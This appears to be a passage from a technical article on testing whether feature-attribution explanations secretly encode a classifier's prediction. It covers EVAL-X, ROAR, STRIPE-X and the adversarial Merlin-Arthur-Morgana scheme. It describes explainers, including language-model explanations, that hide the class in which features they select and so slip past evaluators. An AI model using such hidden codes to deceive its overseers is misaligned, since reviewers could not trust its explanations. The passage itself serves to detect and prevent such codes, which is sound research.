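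EVAL-X's training rarely covers small subsets. Each pixel is kept with probability one half, so the evaluator practically never receives a single pixel on its own, and L2X's selections are unfamiliar inputs. The 11.4% is still plausible, since a background pixel carries little information about a digit. But for subsets of 5% of an image, a low score could also mean that the evaluator is unreliable. Choosing the number of kept features at random first, as Vafa and colleagues did for GPT-2, would cover small subsets much better.

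EVAL-X also trains a new network. Testing a subset with this network measures how well the visible values predict the class, not whether the original network's decision would stay the same. *Don't be fooled* (2023) similarly uses a surrogate model, trained on masked features, to score the explanations of any attribution method.

### Codes that a mask-only test would miss

A network that sees only the masks can detect when the positions of the kept features encode the class, but not when their values do. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with photographs of boats and islands, all of which show both sea and sky. The explainer keeps a piece of sea if the photograph shows a boat and a piece of sky if it shows an island. A new network trained on these pieces learns to classify sea as boat, although sea is equally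 common in both classes.

Now suppose that half of the photographs in each class are upside down. The position of the kept piece would not reveal the class, so a network that sees only the mask would be right half of the time. Rong and colleagues' decomposition would give zero mask information and one bit of feature information, the same as for an honest explanation. Carter and colleagues' selections could also reveal the predicted class in this way, for example by keeping blue pixels whenever the chooser predicts "ship".

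*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding in a way that covers both kinds of code. An explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur, learning that the explainer chose those features changes the probability of the class even when we already know their values. In the three-pixel example, the probability of class A is one half when we know only that pixel 1 is white, and rises to 1 when we learn that the explainer chose that pixel. Likewise, a piece of sea doesn't make a boat more likely until we know that the explainer chose it.

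#### What EVAL-X can and can't detect

Puli and colleagues test existing methods on an example with three random bits, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. An explainer that looks at c and keeps only a or b, whichever matters, is encoding. The kept value alone predicts the label with probability 0.7, because a and b each matter in only half of all cases. Someone who also knows why the explainer kept that bit can predict the label with probability 0.9.

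With a confidence threshold of 0.9, one feature is therefore enough for a network trained on these selections, because the network can use the code. The values alone require two features, c and the bit it points to.

ROAR gives the encoding explainer the best possible score, since nothing that remains after the removal predicts the label. EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average logarithm of the probability that its evaluator assigns to the true label, and higher is better. For a perfect evaluator, the scores work out as follows:

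| What the explainer keeps | Features | EVAL-X score | Encoded information |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c | 1 | −0.44 | 0.15 bits |
| always a | 1 | −0.61 | 0 |
| always c | 1 | −0.69 | 0 |
| c, plus a or b depending on c | 2 | −0.33 | 0 |

The non-encoding explanation with two features gets the highest score. Puli and colleagues prove more generally that no explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score is encoding. But if an explanation may contain only one feature, the encoding one scores highest. A search for small subsets pushes explanations towards this limit.

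Accuracy is an even weaker check than the score. In this example, the evaluator always guesses that the label equals the kept bit, which is right 90% of the time for both the encoding explainer and the non-encoding one. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows the same problem with real text by deliberately encoding predictions in the words selected from film reviews, choosing words that are more common with the predicted label. With only ten words per review, EVAL-X's evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, which was too high for the test to flag the explanations as encoding.

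A high confidence threshold limits how much the mask's shape can add to what the feature values reveal about the class, provided that the confidence is computed from the values alone. The shape can't add more information than the uncertainty that remains once the values are known. With two classes and a 99% probability from the values, that is at most 0.08 bits. The limit doesn't hold if the threshold is applied to a network trained on the selected subsets, because that network's confidence already includes the information in the mask's shape.

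#### Measuring the encoded information

The last column of the table shows a measure that Puli and colleagues propose, the average amount of information that the explainer's choice adds to the values. It is zero exactly when an explanation isn't encoding. Their score STRIPE-X, which builds on this idea, always ranks non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. They used it to find encoding in explanations that language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews.

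This strict ranking must place "always c" above the encoding explanation, although c alone gives no information about the label. STRIPE-X is therefore better suited to rejecting encoded explanations than to comparing how useful explanations are. The measure is also difficult to estimate for photographs. We can count how often each selection occurs in the three-bit example, but almost every photograph may have its own selection of pixels, so the estimate depends on further models and their errors.

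### Adding an opponent

Wäldchen and colleagues prevent codes by training against an opponent. Their system has three parts, named after characters in the legend of King Arthur:

- Merlin selects features from the input to help Arthur name the right class.
- Morgana selects features from the input to make Arthur name the wrong class.
- Arthur classifies the features without knowing who selected them, and may answer "don't know".

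If Merlin sends sea for boats and sky for islands, Morgana can send the sky from a photograph of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". Training penalises Arthur for such mistakes, so it learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to send something that appears in only one of the classes, such as a piece of the boat.

The researchers tested this with census records and a deliberately discriminatory task in which Arthur had to accept only men. Merlin could send one feature per person and was penalized for sending "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin sent "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, regardless of their values, and Arthur learned to infer sex from which feature was sent. When Morgana was included in training, Merlin went back to sending "sex" despite the same penalty, which exposed the discrimination. A larger penalty stopped Merlin from sending it,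 but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

#### What the guarantee says

The theory turns two measurable error rates into a bound on how informative Merlin's features are. Let ε_c be the share of inputs in the worse class on which Arthur fails to give the right answer with Merlin's features, and ε_s the share in the worse class on which Morgana fools it. The precision of a feature is the share of inputs containing it that belong to the right class. If the classes are equally common and Morgana is as good at finding features as Merlin, the average precision is at least

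1 − ε_c − κε_s / (1 − ε_c + κε_s)

If both error rates are 5% and κ is 1, the precision is at least 90%. If κ is 10, the guarantee falls to about 61%.

The number κ describes how unevenly features are spread. Suppose one class has six images with a single fish each and one image with six different fruits, while the other has six images with a single fruit each and one image with all six fish. In this example, κ is 6. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so no single feature is informative. Yet if Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur is right on six of the seven images in each class, and Morgana can exploit the code only on the remaining one.

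Nobody can currently confirm that κ is small for real data. If any set of pixels may count as a feature, κ can in principle grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that it stays modest in practice because features with a large κ would be hard for Merlin to find. In their tests on pairs of MNIST digits, the measured precision was always above the guaranteed bound. The bound was close to the measured precision for large masks, but it dropped sharply for the very small ones that people most want to inspect, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two classes.

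The theory covers only two classes, and the experiments used two small datasets. The method needs an opponent at least as capable as the explainer, and a standard classifier may be easier to train or more accurate than Arthur. The method also explains Arthur's decisions, not those of a network already in use.

Even a sound Arthur can rely on a proxy for the feature that an auditor is looking for. The researchers had removed "relationship" and "marital status" from the census records because both are strongly correlated with sex. When they kept these features, Merlin could use their values to tell Arthur a person's sex without sending "sex" itself. An auditor would see which feature Arthur used, but would still have to recognise that it indicates sex.
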